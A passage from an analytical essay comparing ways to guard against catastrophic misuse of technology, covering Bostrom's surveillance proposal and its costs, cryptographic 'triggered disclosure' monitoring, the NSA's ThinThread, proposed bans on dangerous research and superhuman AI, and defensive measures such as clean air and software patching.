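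Even one such camera per person would cost more than twice Bostrom's target. It would also miss a lot, since much can happen in ten seconds and Bostrom's tag has cameras on several sides rather than one. The table applies Patel's prices to 8.2 billion people. Its last column uses Patel's rule of thumb that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year.

| What the AI examines | Cost per person per year | Cost for the world | Cost per person after two years of tenfold falls |
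|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, one frame every ten seconds | $315 | $2.6 trillion | $3 |
| One camera, one frame every second | $3,150 | $26 trillion | $32 |
| Four cameras, one frame every second | $12,600 | $103 trillion | $126 |

The most demanding version would now cost almost as much as the world produces. If prices kept falling at Patel's rate, it would cost less than $140 in about two years. That is a big assumption, because the project would need so many chips that it could push prices up. However, a sensible designer would save money by having a simple program discard frames in which nothing had changed.

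These figures cover only the analysis of pictures. The tags, sound, data transmission, storage and officers would all cost extra. If the software sent officers one five-minute clip per person each month, reviewing the clips would take about four million full-time staff. One clip per person per day would take about 125 million. The cost therefore depends heavily on the software's false alarm rate, and cheaper AI would not help much if it flagged too many innocent people.

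Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes and reducing what states spend on police, courts and prisons. He does not estimate those savings, but they could make the system attractive even to governments that had no interest in preventing rare catastrophes.

### Building it before the danger appears

A natural reply is that few people would accept a tag round the neck because of an invention that may never come, and that they could wait to accept the tag until the invention exists.

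Bostrom doubts there would be time to build the Panopticon after a dangerous discovery. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it to kill on a huge scale. The world could then have days, or even hours, to respond, but building the Panopticon and winning support for it would take many years. He also points out that both superpowers in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

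He suggests building the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance without using it to anything like its full extent. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk of oppression even if nobody intended to put it to full use. He also thinks a careful system begun in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

A system on standby would help only if most of it were already in place. Billions of people would need tags at home, and networks and trained officers would have to be ready to carry and review the data. Somebody would still have to teach the software to recognise an invention a few days old. That is much closer to running the system than the word "standby" suggests. The alternative is to run it all the time, with the full expense and loss of privacy, against a danger nobody has yet identified.

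Bostrom expects public attitudes to depend on whether warnings come first. If a few great cities were lost, he thinks the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and the Panopticon might seem mild by comparison. Without such warnings, the public might never be willing to act.

### How far Bostrom endorses it

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He considers the need to guard against the technologies it describes a considerable reason for comprehensive surveillance and strong global governance, one whose strength is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. But he sees weighty arguments on both sides and "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He writes that he will say almost nothing about the possible downsides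 of these measures, partly because they are well known, and that this does not mean he finds them weak.

Some of Bostrom's critics leave these qualifications out. Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote one critique, responded to the objection that he had treated an analysis as a recommendation by saying that the paper is "overall unclear" on this. He cited its opening list of policy implications, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need real-time worldwide surveillance. Other readers have criticized the presentation, because Bostrom published in a policy journal and emphasized turnkey totalitarianism in interviews for the general public.

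The sentence Tabarrok cites is about what a general capacity would require. A reader can accept it while thinking the drawbacks too great, so it is wrong to describe the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan for the present world. However, he develops the case for surveillance at length and leaves most of the case against it to others. In his conclusion, he also urges people who can influence such matters to consider that fundamental changes may be the only general protection.

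Sympathetic readers also simplify Bostrom's argument. Nielsen describes the Panopticon as an extreme solution, best considered if the hypothesis is very likely true and some catastrophic technology is imminent. Bostrom's paper goes further, arguing that waiting until the technology is imminent may be too late. Matthew van der Merwe, who worked for Bostrom, pointed out that the paper calls for effective global governance as well as surveillance. A single state that refused to watch its citizens could leave everyone else at risk.

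Tabarrok raised a more substantial objection: good enough vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered pandemic without surveillance. One reply was that Bostrom is discussing a technology that devastates civilization by default, so he assumes that defences have failed. That is a correct reading of Bostrom, but it means his argument can't show whether defences against a real pathogen would fail.

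*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that even if surveillance worked well, people who believed it would stop every attack would probably neglect their other defences, so an attack that got through would do more damage.

### Armstrong's case for total surveillance

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had made a broader case six years earlier. In *Life in the fishbowl*, Armstrong (2013) expected that most people would one day live under total surveillance and that some might even like it. In an extract that Gizmodo published, he wrote that he would never argue that the benefits outweigh the potential downsides, but that people who are going to be watched anyway should know what benefits to demand, since governments might not provide them willingly.

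Several of these benefits involve replacing some other form of protection. In the blog post *Enlightened surveillance* (2013), Armstrong predicted that rational criminals would find other jobs, leaving a small rapid-reaction force to handle "the occasional irrational outbreak". Airports could stop searching passengers if nobody had the privacy to build a bomb. States that could see one another's forces could keep smaller armies and perhaps give up nuclear weapons. He also expected surveillance to lower the chance of "private Armageddon", a disaster caused by one person.

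These savings come mostly from deterring people who respond to incentives. Armstrong treats irrational outbreaks as a minor remaining problem, but they are the whole problem in Bostrom's argument. A small force could handle them only if each one did limited damage.

Armstrong's point about disease is more relevant to mass harm, because surveillance might still help after an attack. In *As privacy falls, freedom rises*, Roggeveen (2013) quotes his claim that perfect surveillance and proper procedures would let the world avoid pandemics altogether, by quickly finding and isolating the infected. A record of everyone's movements would make it easier to trace contacts. But cameras can't show who is infected, so the method would also need fast tests, and it would struggle with a disease that spreads before anyone feels ill.

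Armstrong also gives an example, which he admits is extreme, of surveillance replacing secrecy. If people watched everyone on Earth and every gram of uranium, he suggested, they could publish the plans for the atomic bomb, because nobody could build one unnoticed. The example depends on the bomb needing a rare material that inspectors can track. If a bomb could be made from glass and batteries, watching people would be almost the only protection left once the plans were published.

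## The case for automated monitors that reveal only threats

Inspectors can track uranium without intruding on most of private life. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep uranium at home, and a detector that responds only to uranium reveals almost nothing else about the people it checks. Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann want the monitoring of other dangerous technologies to be equally narrow. Triggered disclosure is meant to achieve this by having machines examine far more than any police force does now but show people only the threats.

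Peterson and colleagues sketched the idea in a few lines of their Foresight paper and developed it in Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of their book *Gaming the Future*. They mean it as a middle course between a surveillance state and Brin's open cameras. They write that people should be "aghast" at the surveillance involved and do what they can to fight it, but should also work out which kind they could live with in case they lose.

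### A dog that barks only at bombs

The chapter borrows an example from a 2018 talk by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in which a police officer wants to know whether a bag holds a bomb. The officer can find out by opening the bag, but will then see everything else in it, some of it perhaps very personal. A bomb-sniffing dog removes most of the conflict between finding bombs and protecting privacy, because the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks.

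How much privacy this protects depends on the dog's accuracy. If it barks at one in twenty harmless bags, the officer searches one in twenty innocent travellers. The dog also makes the officer easier to hold to account, since the bag's owner can see that a dog checked it and hear whether the dog barked.

Garfinkel thinks that in much of policing, software could do what a sniffer dog does, which is to flag a threat without revealing anything else. Staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) looked up their partners and former partners often enough to have a slang word for it, LOVEINT, and a program would have no personal motive to do this. Investigators can also measure a program's error rate, whereas nobody knows how often a particular officer's suspicions are right. Garfinkel and others have since called the general aim "structured transparency", meaning that people can use information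 only for an agreed purpose.

### Testing data that nobody can read

In the Foresight scheme, sensors would encrypt their recordings, and software would test the encrypted data for the agreed signs of danger. Nothing would become readable without a match. The original paper left open who would respond to an alarm. The chapter gives the job to robots and predicts that they will be much cheaper than human police. Different parties would run separate parts of the network, and each part would watch the others as well as the public. If one part broke the rules, the others would shut it down together.

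Cryptographers have several ways to test data without reading it. One is to split each reading into random pieces that reveal nothing separately. Suppose two sensors record 7 and 5 units of a chemical, and the authorities may know only the total. The first sensor splits its 7 into 52 and −45, and the second splits its 5 into −31 and 36. One organisation receives 52 and −31, which add up to 21. Another receives −45 and 36, which add up to −9. The two results add up to 12, the correct total, though neither organisation has seen the 7 or the 5. More elaborate versions of this method, called secure multiparty computation, can reveal only whether the total exceeds an alarm level.

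Garfinkel gives the example of detectives who want to know whose phone was near all three banks robbed by the same person. Traditionally, they would collect the records of tens of thousands of people and look for names that appeared in the records from all three locations. A 2014 paper showed how to extract only those names, perhaps one or two. Homomorphic encryption does something similar by letting a single computer calculate with scrambled numbers and produce a scrambled answer that only the holder of a key can read. The Foresight chapter mentions face-recognition systems that use this encryption to report only whether a suspect appears in a picture.

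These methods hide the data, but the public would also want to know that the software was applying the agreed test. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man thinks a red ball and a green ball are identical. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. Anyone who sees colour can tell him each time whether he swapped them. A bluffer would have to guess, and would guess right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The man is eventually convinced that the colours differ, without learning which ball is red. According to Garfinkel, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll showed in 2016 that an agency could often use such proofs to convince the public that it was following an approved procedure, without publishing the procedure.

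Homomorphic encryption that allows any calculation could be very expensive, because it has typically slowed computers down by a factor of thousands. Patel's lowest figure for AI analysis is $315 a year for one camera per person, and even a thousandfold increase would raise that to $315,000. A designer could avoid most of this cost by having a program inside the camera examine the picture before encryption and send out only alarms. This is closer to how the dog works, but everybody would have to trust the camera.

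### The active shield

The idea for the robots comes from Drexler's active shield, which would have to be in place before an attack began. Drexler was worried about machines that copy themselves. He warned, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He has since written that the ideas behind such statements were obsolete within a few years. Peterson and colleagues are less concerned about accidents than about people who build weapons on purpose.

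They consider defence against an attack "much more achievable" than preventing anyone from attempting one. They don't say why, but other parts of their paper suggest a reason. Prevention means finding a few people in a small laboratory using general-purpose machines that many others use harmlessly. A large illegal drug trade has survived decades of policing, and the makers of a weapon could use the same hidden channels. An attack, however, has to leave the laboratory and reach its victims, so a shield would only have to recognise destruction, much as a white blood cell attacks a germ regardless of where it came from.

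In a mailing-list exchange with Bostrom (1997), Anders Sandberg used the same comparison to argue that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect, since immune systems use a lot of energy and still let animals get sick. Bostrom replied that "shield" might then be misleading, because it suggests a wall, while these machines would have to be everywhere. The essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* adds that the defensive machines would eventually have to copy themselves to keep up with the machines they fought. It also reports Bill Joy's objection that such an immune system would itself be dangerous.

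The argument that defence is easier applies best to attacks that start small and grow. A shield could destroy the first thousand replicating machines and save everyone else, but it would have no time to stop a nuclear explosion. Germs also start small and grow, but nobody can yet build machines that hunt them through the air and people's bodies. Until then, we have to rely on vaccines, air filters and early detection of outbreaks. An active shield is therefore largely a physical defence with sensors attached, and its success would not show that monitoring can replace physical defences.

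### ThinThread

Peterson and her co-authors offer one precedent, an NSA prototype called ThinThread. Two NSA technical officials, Bill Binney and Ed Loomis, developed the software with a small team in the late 1990s to pick out useful messages from internet traffic. In Computer Weekly's *Bill Binney, the 'original' NSA whistleblower, on Snowden, 9/11 and illegal surveillance*, Binney said that the system encrypted Americans' data automatically. Analysts could have decrypted it only after a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. Three weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA told Binney and Loomis that it was cancelling the project. It later built a mass surveillance programme, Stellar Wind, without the encryption.

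The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) supports much of this account. ThinThread masked Americans' communications, and some of its analytical parts went into Stellar Wind without the privacy protections. But the article also reports the NSA's reasons for rejecting ThinThread, which the Foresight chapter leaves out. Michael Hayden, then director of the NSA, rejected it because lawyers doubted that it would work on a global scale and feared that it would take in too much American data. Years later, Hayden maintained that it could not have handled the volume and variety of modern communications.

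Outsiders cannot settle who was right. The Pentagon's inspector general compared ThinThread with Trailblazer, the contractor-built system that the NSA preferred, in *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), but the public version is so heavily redacted that readers cannot tell how well ThinThread performed. The main evidence for the judge's role in decryption is Binney's own account.

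The loss of the encryption is better documented. According to two intelligence officials cited in a 2006 Baltimore Sun article, the NSA regarded the encryption as unnecessary because President Bush's order allowing it to analyse domestic phone records did not require it to protect anyone's identity (quoted in emptywheel, *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs*, 2011). Schneier's *Privacy-Enhanced Data Mining* (2006) discusses software that would compare passenger lists with terrorist watch lists and reveal only the matches. Schneier wrote that researchers had proposed such tools since the late 1980s. He thought the problem was that nobody in law enforcement had an incentive to use them.

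Masking also failed to satisfy the law. In 1999 the NSA proposed tracing calls through masked American phone numbers, so that even its analysts would not see the real numbers. The Justice Department replied that this was still electronic surveillance and was not permissible, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (2009), which does not mention ThinThread at this point. A government that wanted triggered disclosure would probably have to change the law first, because American officials had treated a machine search as a search even when no person saw the name.

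The NSA later ran an automatic alert system that compared each day's incoming phone records with a list of numbers. Every number on the list was supposed to meet an agreed standard of suspicion, but emptywheel reported from government figures that only 11 per cent did. NSA (2013) explained that analysts could not trace an unapproved number's contacts through the stored records until it met the standard. Encrypting the phone records would not have kept unapproved numbers off the list, but a zero-knowledge proof that a court had approved every entry might have, if the court had insisted on seeing one.

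ThinThread is evidence that engineers can build a monitor that masks what it collects. We don't know whether it would have found plots that other systems missed, and the agency that ran it could remove the masking at any time. The Foresight chapter draws much the same warning from ThinThread, that any power able to deploy a monitoring network that respects privacy could also deploy an equally powerful one that does not.

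### The difficulties its designers concede

The separate monitors are supposed to check one another, but they can only catch misconduct they can see. They could observe and respond to one of them using force illegally, but they would see nothing if it secretly passed somebody's data to a blackmailer. Peterson and her co-authors call this problem "double non-transparency", meaning that the system has to hide what it observes and also prove that it is hiding it from everybody.

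Cryptography solves part of this problem. When two organisations hold the pieces of each reading, as in the chemical example, neither can leak the reading alone. If more organisations hold pieces, more of them would have to conspire to leak it. But a zero-knowledge proof covers only the calculation it describes, and cannot show that nobody made a second copy of the data. A camera also captures its picture unencrypted, so its maker could keep a copy before any of these protections apply.

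Software can also reach wrong conclusions if its sensors supply false data. Designers of blockchains, which are databases that many computers keep jointly, call this the oracle problem. For example, a contract that automatically pays out when it rains needs an outside source of weather data. The Foresight chapter describes two attempts at a solution. Augur, a prediction market, rewards people for reporting outcomes correctly, and Chainlink combines reports from several sources so that one bad source matters less. These methods suit election results and prices, which many people can check. They help much less with a private laboratory, where there may be only one sensor and its owner may be the person being monitored, so the problem remains unsolved for this kind of monitoring.

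Somebody also has to define danger before the software can look for it. Peterson and her co-authors are fairly hopeful about molecular manufacturing, because engineers could simulate its machines long before anyone could build them, which would give them time to work out what to look for. They are less sure about discoveries whose danger emerges gradually or that experts disagree about. The software would not be looking for a blogger's surprise discovery of the kind that worries Bostrom.

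Encryption could confine dangerous knowledge to fewer people than Bostrom's Panopticon would. His freedom officers would all have to know what a dangerous arrangement looked like, whereas software could compare encrypted data with an encrypted list whose contents only a few people knew. Although anybody could inspect the system's design under the Foresight proposal, the public could not judge whether a secret list was fair or too broad. It would have to trust whoever approved the list, and Kroll's proofs could show only that the list in use was the approved one.

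The chapter offers no way to observe molecular activity. Harmless and dangerous biological work can differ only in which molecules are in the tube, so a monitor would have to check the molecules themselves. The chapter calls this a "daunting challenge" and foresees "almost unimaginable surveillance levels". It says homes probably could not remain private from the sensors, since a small building might be enough to make a great many weapons. A dog can smell explosives through a closed bag, but nobody has a sensor that can do the same for every dangerous germ in every laboratory and spare room, and encryption does not provide one.

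The last difficulty is that a country shielded against every attack could attack others without fear of retaliation. Its rivals would know this and would have a reason to strike before the shield was finished, which would give the country a reason to hurry or to strike first itself. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a scenario in which military strategists explore how molecular manufacturing could be used in war and are shaken by what they find. They keep finding ways for the leading power to disable all its opponents safely, while defences seem possible "in principle, but not in time".

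Peterson and colleagues propose that all parties design the shield together in the open and deploy it at the same time. They admit that the opportunity "seems unlikely to be successfully exploited", because one side may be ready early. In the later chapter, they repeat that they have "no simple answer" and say they greatly fear that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. They suggest modest first steps, such as mutual defence pacts and recorders in armed drones whose footage would become public after twenty years. These steps might build habits of openness, but they would not remove the advantage of going first.

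### What exists in 2025 and 2026

No government runs anything like the full scheme, and the largest recent systems mostly reveal much more than threats. The Center for Humane Technology (2026) reports that by September 2026, companies such as Flock and Axon had installed hundreds of thousands of licence-plate cameras across the United States, giving police huge amounts of data about private citizens. These cameras record every passing driver, and police can search the records without an agreed sign of danger.

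Apple came closer to triggered disclosure in 2021, when it announced software that would check photographs being uploaded to its online storage against fingerprints of known images of child abuse. The company could have decrypted the matching pictures only after an account passed a threshold, initially about thirty matches. Researchers soon produced harmless pictures with matching fingerprints, and critics warned that governments would demand that Apple search for other images too. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Its task was much easier than that of a monitor looking for weapons, because it was searching for specific images that investigators already had.

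SecureDNA, a free service for companies that make DNA to order, applies similar cryptography to a danger that could kill many people. It compares encrypted orders with a protected list of dangerous sequences, so harmless customers' purchases stay hidden from the service. But it checks only the orders that companies submit, not what happens in a laboratory afterwards.

AI developers also analyse how people use their models without having staff read every conversation. Anthropic described a system called Clio in December 2024 and used it in 2025 for studies of how people use its model Claude at work. In Clio, Claude summarises each conversation, groups similar ones, and writes a description of each group for analysts, leaving out personal details. OpenAI similarly used automatic classifiers in a 2025 study of ChatGPT so that no researcher read users' messages.

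Privacy in these systems depends more on company policy than on cryptography, because the developer holds the conversations and could read them. The developer also chooses the categories, runs the software and checks its own work, and no outside monitor can shut the system down. Clio's published studies leave out groups with too few users, since a rare conversation might identify someone. This makes sense for studying ordinary use, but it would also hide a lone person planning an attack nobody else had thought of. Anthropic's real-time filters for dangerous requests are closer to a tripwire because they examine conversations one at a time, but they too cover only people who use Anthropic's models.

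## The case for prohibition and physical defence instead

Brin, Bostrom and Peterson's group all expect dangerous technology to arrive, and they ask who should watch the people who might misuse it. Other writers would put most of the effort into keeping anyone from creating that technology or, if they assume it will spread, into making attacks fail.

### Joy's relinquishment

In Wired (2000), Bill Joy argued for giving up the most dangerous technologies, a policy he called "relinquishment". It meant limiting their development by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He worried most about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because germs or machines that copy themselves could spread from a single release. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials, but Joy feared that people could misuse these newer technologies with little more than knowledge.

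Joy reached this conclusion partly by ruling out defence. He quoted the novelist Arthur C. Clarke on the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down Soviet missiles. Clarke thought even very expensive local defences would let a few per cent through. Joy expected shields against engineered germs and nanomachines to come too late and to be dangerous themselves.

Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so American research might arm terrorists. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent is weaker than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for about two decades. Giving up a weapon is also easier than giving up a field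 of research that produces medicines.

Joy wrote that relinquishment would have to be verified, and that this becomes harder as the forbidden work comes to look more like legitimate work. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task because atomic tests are conspicuous and radioactivity is easy to measure. Companies worldwide use genetic techniques, so Joy thought a ban would need checks like those for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", online and in laboratories. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

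He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics and to report violations, even at high personal cost. This is mutual monitoring within a profession. It avoids one weakness of Brin's cameras, because a colleague in the same lab is much more likely than a neighbour to know what the equipment is for, but it does nothing about someone who works alone.

A ban also requires a good guess about which research is dangerous. Joy thought molecular manufacturing would quite likely arrive within 20 years, but 26 years later it still does not exist. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. If governments had acted on his forecast, they would have spent decades policing laboratories for a danger that has not appeared. But Joy's defenders could reply that a ban has to come early, because nobody can take the knowledge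 back.

### A law against superhuman AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a narrower ban in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He expects that an AI far more intelligent than people would kill everyone, whoever built it and for whatever purpose, which is a different danger from a person misusing AI. His proposal is still relevant because he tries to show that a worldwide ban could work without watching everybody.

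Under a draft treaty from Yudkowsky's organisation, governments would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. The ban would have to apply everywhere, since a superhuman AI built in Iceland would be as deadly to Americans as one built in America. If a country built an unmonitored datacentre, the treaty's members would first try diplomacy and, if that failed, destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons. He wants them to say so plainly in advance, because wars have started when one government misjudged what another would fight over.

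Critics say that a ban on building superintelligence would need a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky answers that people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments then slowed the spread for decades without the International Atomic Energy Agency giving ordinary people daily orders. He writes that, for nearly everybody, the new law would add only a prohibition on spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal datacentre to build a superintelligence.

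The argument depends on the project costing billions. Only a state or a large company can afford that, and both have a lot to lose, so threats should usually deter them. Inspectors also have a fair chance of finding a large building full of chips. But the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If individuals could eventually train a forbidden model at home, inspectors would have to watch private computers, and the ban would start to need something like Bostrom's Panopticon. Governments could also ban research into cheaper training methods, but would then face Joy's problem of policing knowledge.

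The ban would only partly protect against misuse by individuals. It could prevent AI from giving future attackers much more help than it does now, but it would not cover models small enough to run on ordinary computers, and it would not regulate biological laboratories.

### Defensive acceleration and adaptation

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, takes the opposite approach in *d/acc*. He wants people to speed up the technologies that protect more than they harm, without giving more power to central authorities, and calls this defensive acceleration. He thinks that holding back technology in general would sacrifice too much and reward whoever cheated.

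Buterin also rejects Bostrom's freedom tag, because he thinks the central authority is often the source of the danger. He writes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spread through the air. The second example is stronger, because the origin of Covid is still in dispute. An organisation running mass surveillance could make similar mistakes about what its cameras show.

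Bernardi and colleagues give a more general account, which divides the path to harm into stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the attack does some initial damage, and that damage leads to more. Controls on AI models target the first two stages, and the measures Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation target the rest. Their examples for a cyberattack on a power grid include better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute across borders to discourage attempts, AI-assisted security software to make an attempt less likely to succeed, and spare equipment and repair plans to limit the damage if one does.

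Adaptation has a clear advantage over prohibition because it leaves useful work alone. Removing virology knowledge from an AI model may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists trying to fight disease. Installing air filters doesn't hinder their work. But Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and say they are not assessing the merits of the particular measures they list.

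### How defence works against disease

Buterin illustrates his idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Health workers stopped two previous outbreaks by detecting them early through wastewater tests and social media analysis, but this virus spreads further. Within a day of scientists sequencing its genome, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most people rely on the filters and ventilation already in buildings. They put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks, and any modern medical facility could make it. About 60 per cent of people follow the advice, and the pandemic disappears in two months.

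The story is fiction, but its arithmetic is sound. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would normally infect three, and that cleaner air halves that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then follow the advice, and doing so cuts the infections they pass on by 70 per cent, the average falls to about 0.87. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about 25 new cases, compared with nearly six million without any defence.

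None of these measures has to work perfectly, so Clarke's comparison with missiles fails for disease. If one nuclear missile in fifty gets through, it still destroys a city, but an outbreak may die out even if a building's filters miss some of the virus.

Clean air is the least familiar of these defences. Complex Systems' *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett* compares it to clean water. Engineers have long treated water with ultraviolet light but have done this much less with air. The older type of germ-killing lamp can irritate skin and cause cancer. Works in Progress' *Seeing the light* describes a newer type, far-UVC, which disables germs with shorter wavelengths that the article calls harmless to people. It also describes ways to shine the light only on air away from people, in case there are unknown risks. Filters and lamps work on unidentified germs too, so an attacker gains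 little by inventing a new airborne one.

Good defences might also deter some attackers. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* suggests a would-be terrorist may not bother with an attack that seems bound to fail. (Its author worked on far-UVC and admits to a possible bias.) The prospect of failure could deter even some of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because someone indifferent to punishment may still care about failing. There is no evidence yet of how many attackers would think this way.

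### The PHP flaws of October 2026

To prevent software attacks, defenders have to find flaws before attackers do and then repair every copy of the program. In October 2026 they had to do this under great pressure for PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. Two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, and perhaps steal data or alter the site as a result. According to *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), an account by the security company OffSeq, the flaws affected versions as far back as 5.4, released in 2012.

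Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts them among the flaws AI has discovered. If so, AI found flaws that people had apparently missed for fourteen years.

Then word leaked before the fixes were ready. PHP's developers released them on 21 October, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected reactions from that day. A security company advised owners to consider taking their sites offline until they could install the update. Another writer told readers to expect many sites to go down while their owners installed it.

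Amazon later found that someone had tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the repairs were released. OffSeq's decoy servers, which exist only to attract and record attacks, received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the release. Over roughly two days, OffSeq recorded attempts from nine internet addresses, but it could not tell from the decoys whether an attack would have succeeded.

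Some attacks elsewhere succeeded, though not on a mass scale, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. OffSeq reports that attackers compromised devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and that millions of servers remained vulnerable after the release.

Nobody knows how much damage attackers would have done without the emergency effort, so this may not count as a victory for defence. The flaws may have been hard to use on a large scale, and Irei asks in the headline whether the alarm was "mass hysteria". The case does show that defenders can protect many people without knowing who the attackers are. A small group of developers can repair PHP, but the work slows down when the owners of millions of machines have to install the repair. OffSeq lists no repair for versions older than 7.4.

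### Where defence may fail

A website can install a software fix within minutes of its release, but a vaccine has to be given to each person individually. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2018) writes that if defenders have not vaccinated most people against a new germ beforehand, they must detect the attack, identify the germ, and then develop, test, manufacture (perhaps in billions of doses), distribute and administer a remedy, all before the disease takes hold. He adds that governments or other decision-makers must also choose correctly, and in time, to put the defence into action.

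Failure at any of these eight points can ruin the effort. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the chance of all eight succeeding would be only about 43 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each would need a chance of nearly 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a country with excellent vaccine laboratories could still fail because it noticed the outbreak too late or could not distribute the doses.

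Clean air and masks are valuable largely because they can work before anyone has identified the germ. A filter that is already running slows the spread of disease, which gives vaccine makers more time. But somebody has to pay for filters and germicidal lamps in a great many buildings years before an attack that may never come, and clean air and masks do little against a germ that spreads through food, insects or touch.

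Sotos also worries that attackers could keep changing the germ. He points out that if a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, people would remain vulnerable for a million years. This is a good argument against relying on vaccines made for one germ at a time, but a weaker one against filters, which can remove many kinds of germs.

Some weapons might have no defence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap set of instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group cause a catastrophe. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on what defences exist. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented.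 His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds that implausible, but he thinks self-copying machines that are easy to make and hard to stop are plausible. The only protection might then be to suppress the research that leads to them, as Joy proposed.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply a similar objection to AI policy. They are pessimistic about a future in which governments regulate AI lightly, powerful models spread to almost everyone, and society relies on defensive technology. They argue that the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and expect some, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to make than to stop. Threats of retaliation would not deter suicide terrorists, so each kind of attack would need its own defence. Barnett and Scher grant that defensive acceleration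 might still avoid some of the risks.

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, prefer a policy close to Yudkowsky's, in which governments would build the means to halt advanced AI development and eventually use them. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation and low under a halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and the low one assumes that the halt holds. But their point that every field needs a defence is a serious one for Buterin, because air filters would not protect a city's electricity supply from a cyberattack.

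Buterin concedes part of this. One criticism of his earlier writing that he found especially compelling was that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready. If legal liability for harm proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep working. He regards this as a stopgap, because in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

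### The monitoring that remains

Buterin's defences need a lot of monitoring, mostly of germs rather than people. A wastewater test can show that a disease has reached a district without showing who has it. In the pandemic he imagines, thousands of people share readings from their air testers, using cryptography that makes the data hard to trace or misuse. Decoy servers record attacks without watching what innocent people do. Such monitoring usually detects an attack only after it has begun, so it can help contain the damage but seldom helps catch someone who is still preparing.

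Barnett and Scher go further and leave room for surveillance of people. They list it as an open research question for a world where everyone has powerful AI, asking under what conditions it could work and how to prevent abuse. Their suggestions include using AI monitors whose memories are wiped afterwards, which resembles triggered disclosure. They also suggest monitoring orders for synthetic DNA, which they think could reduce some biological risks at little cost.

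Prohibition and defence both still require monitoring. Buterin would use it for the smaller task of detecting attacks early, and Yudkowsky would limit it mainly to chips and datacentres for as long as dangerous AI needs them. Joy's ban would require extensive monitoring, because inspectors would have to check ordinary laboratories and companies throughout the world.

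## Whether informal enforcement works beyond small groups

Brin's open cameras and Joy's code of ethics both rely on ordinary people to act on what they see. Someone has to notice a neighbour or colleague doing something suspicious, decide to intervene, and accept the trouble that follows. Anthropologists have observed people doing this in groups of a few dozen. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people still do it in larger groups, or when each person can watch only some of the others.

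### How a band keeps its members in line

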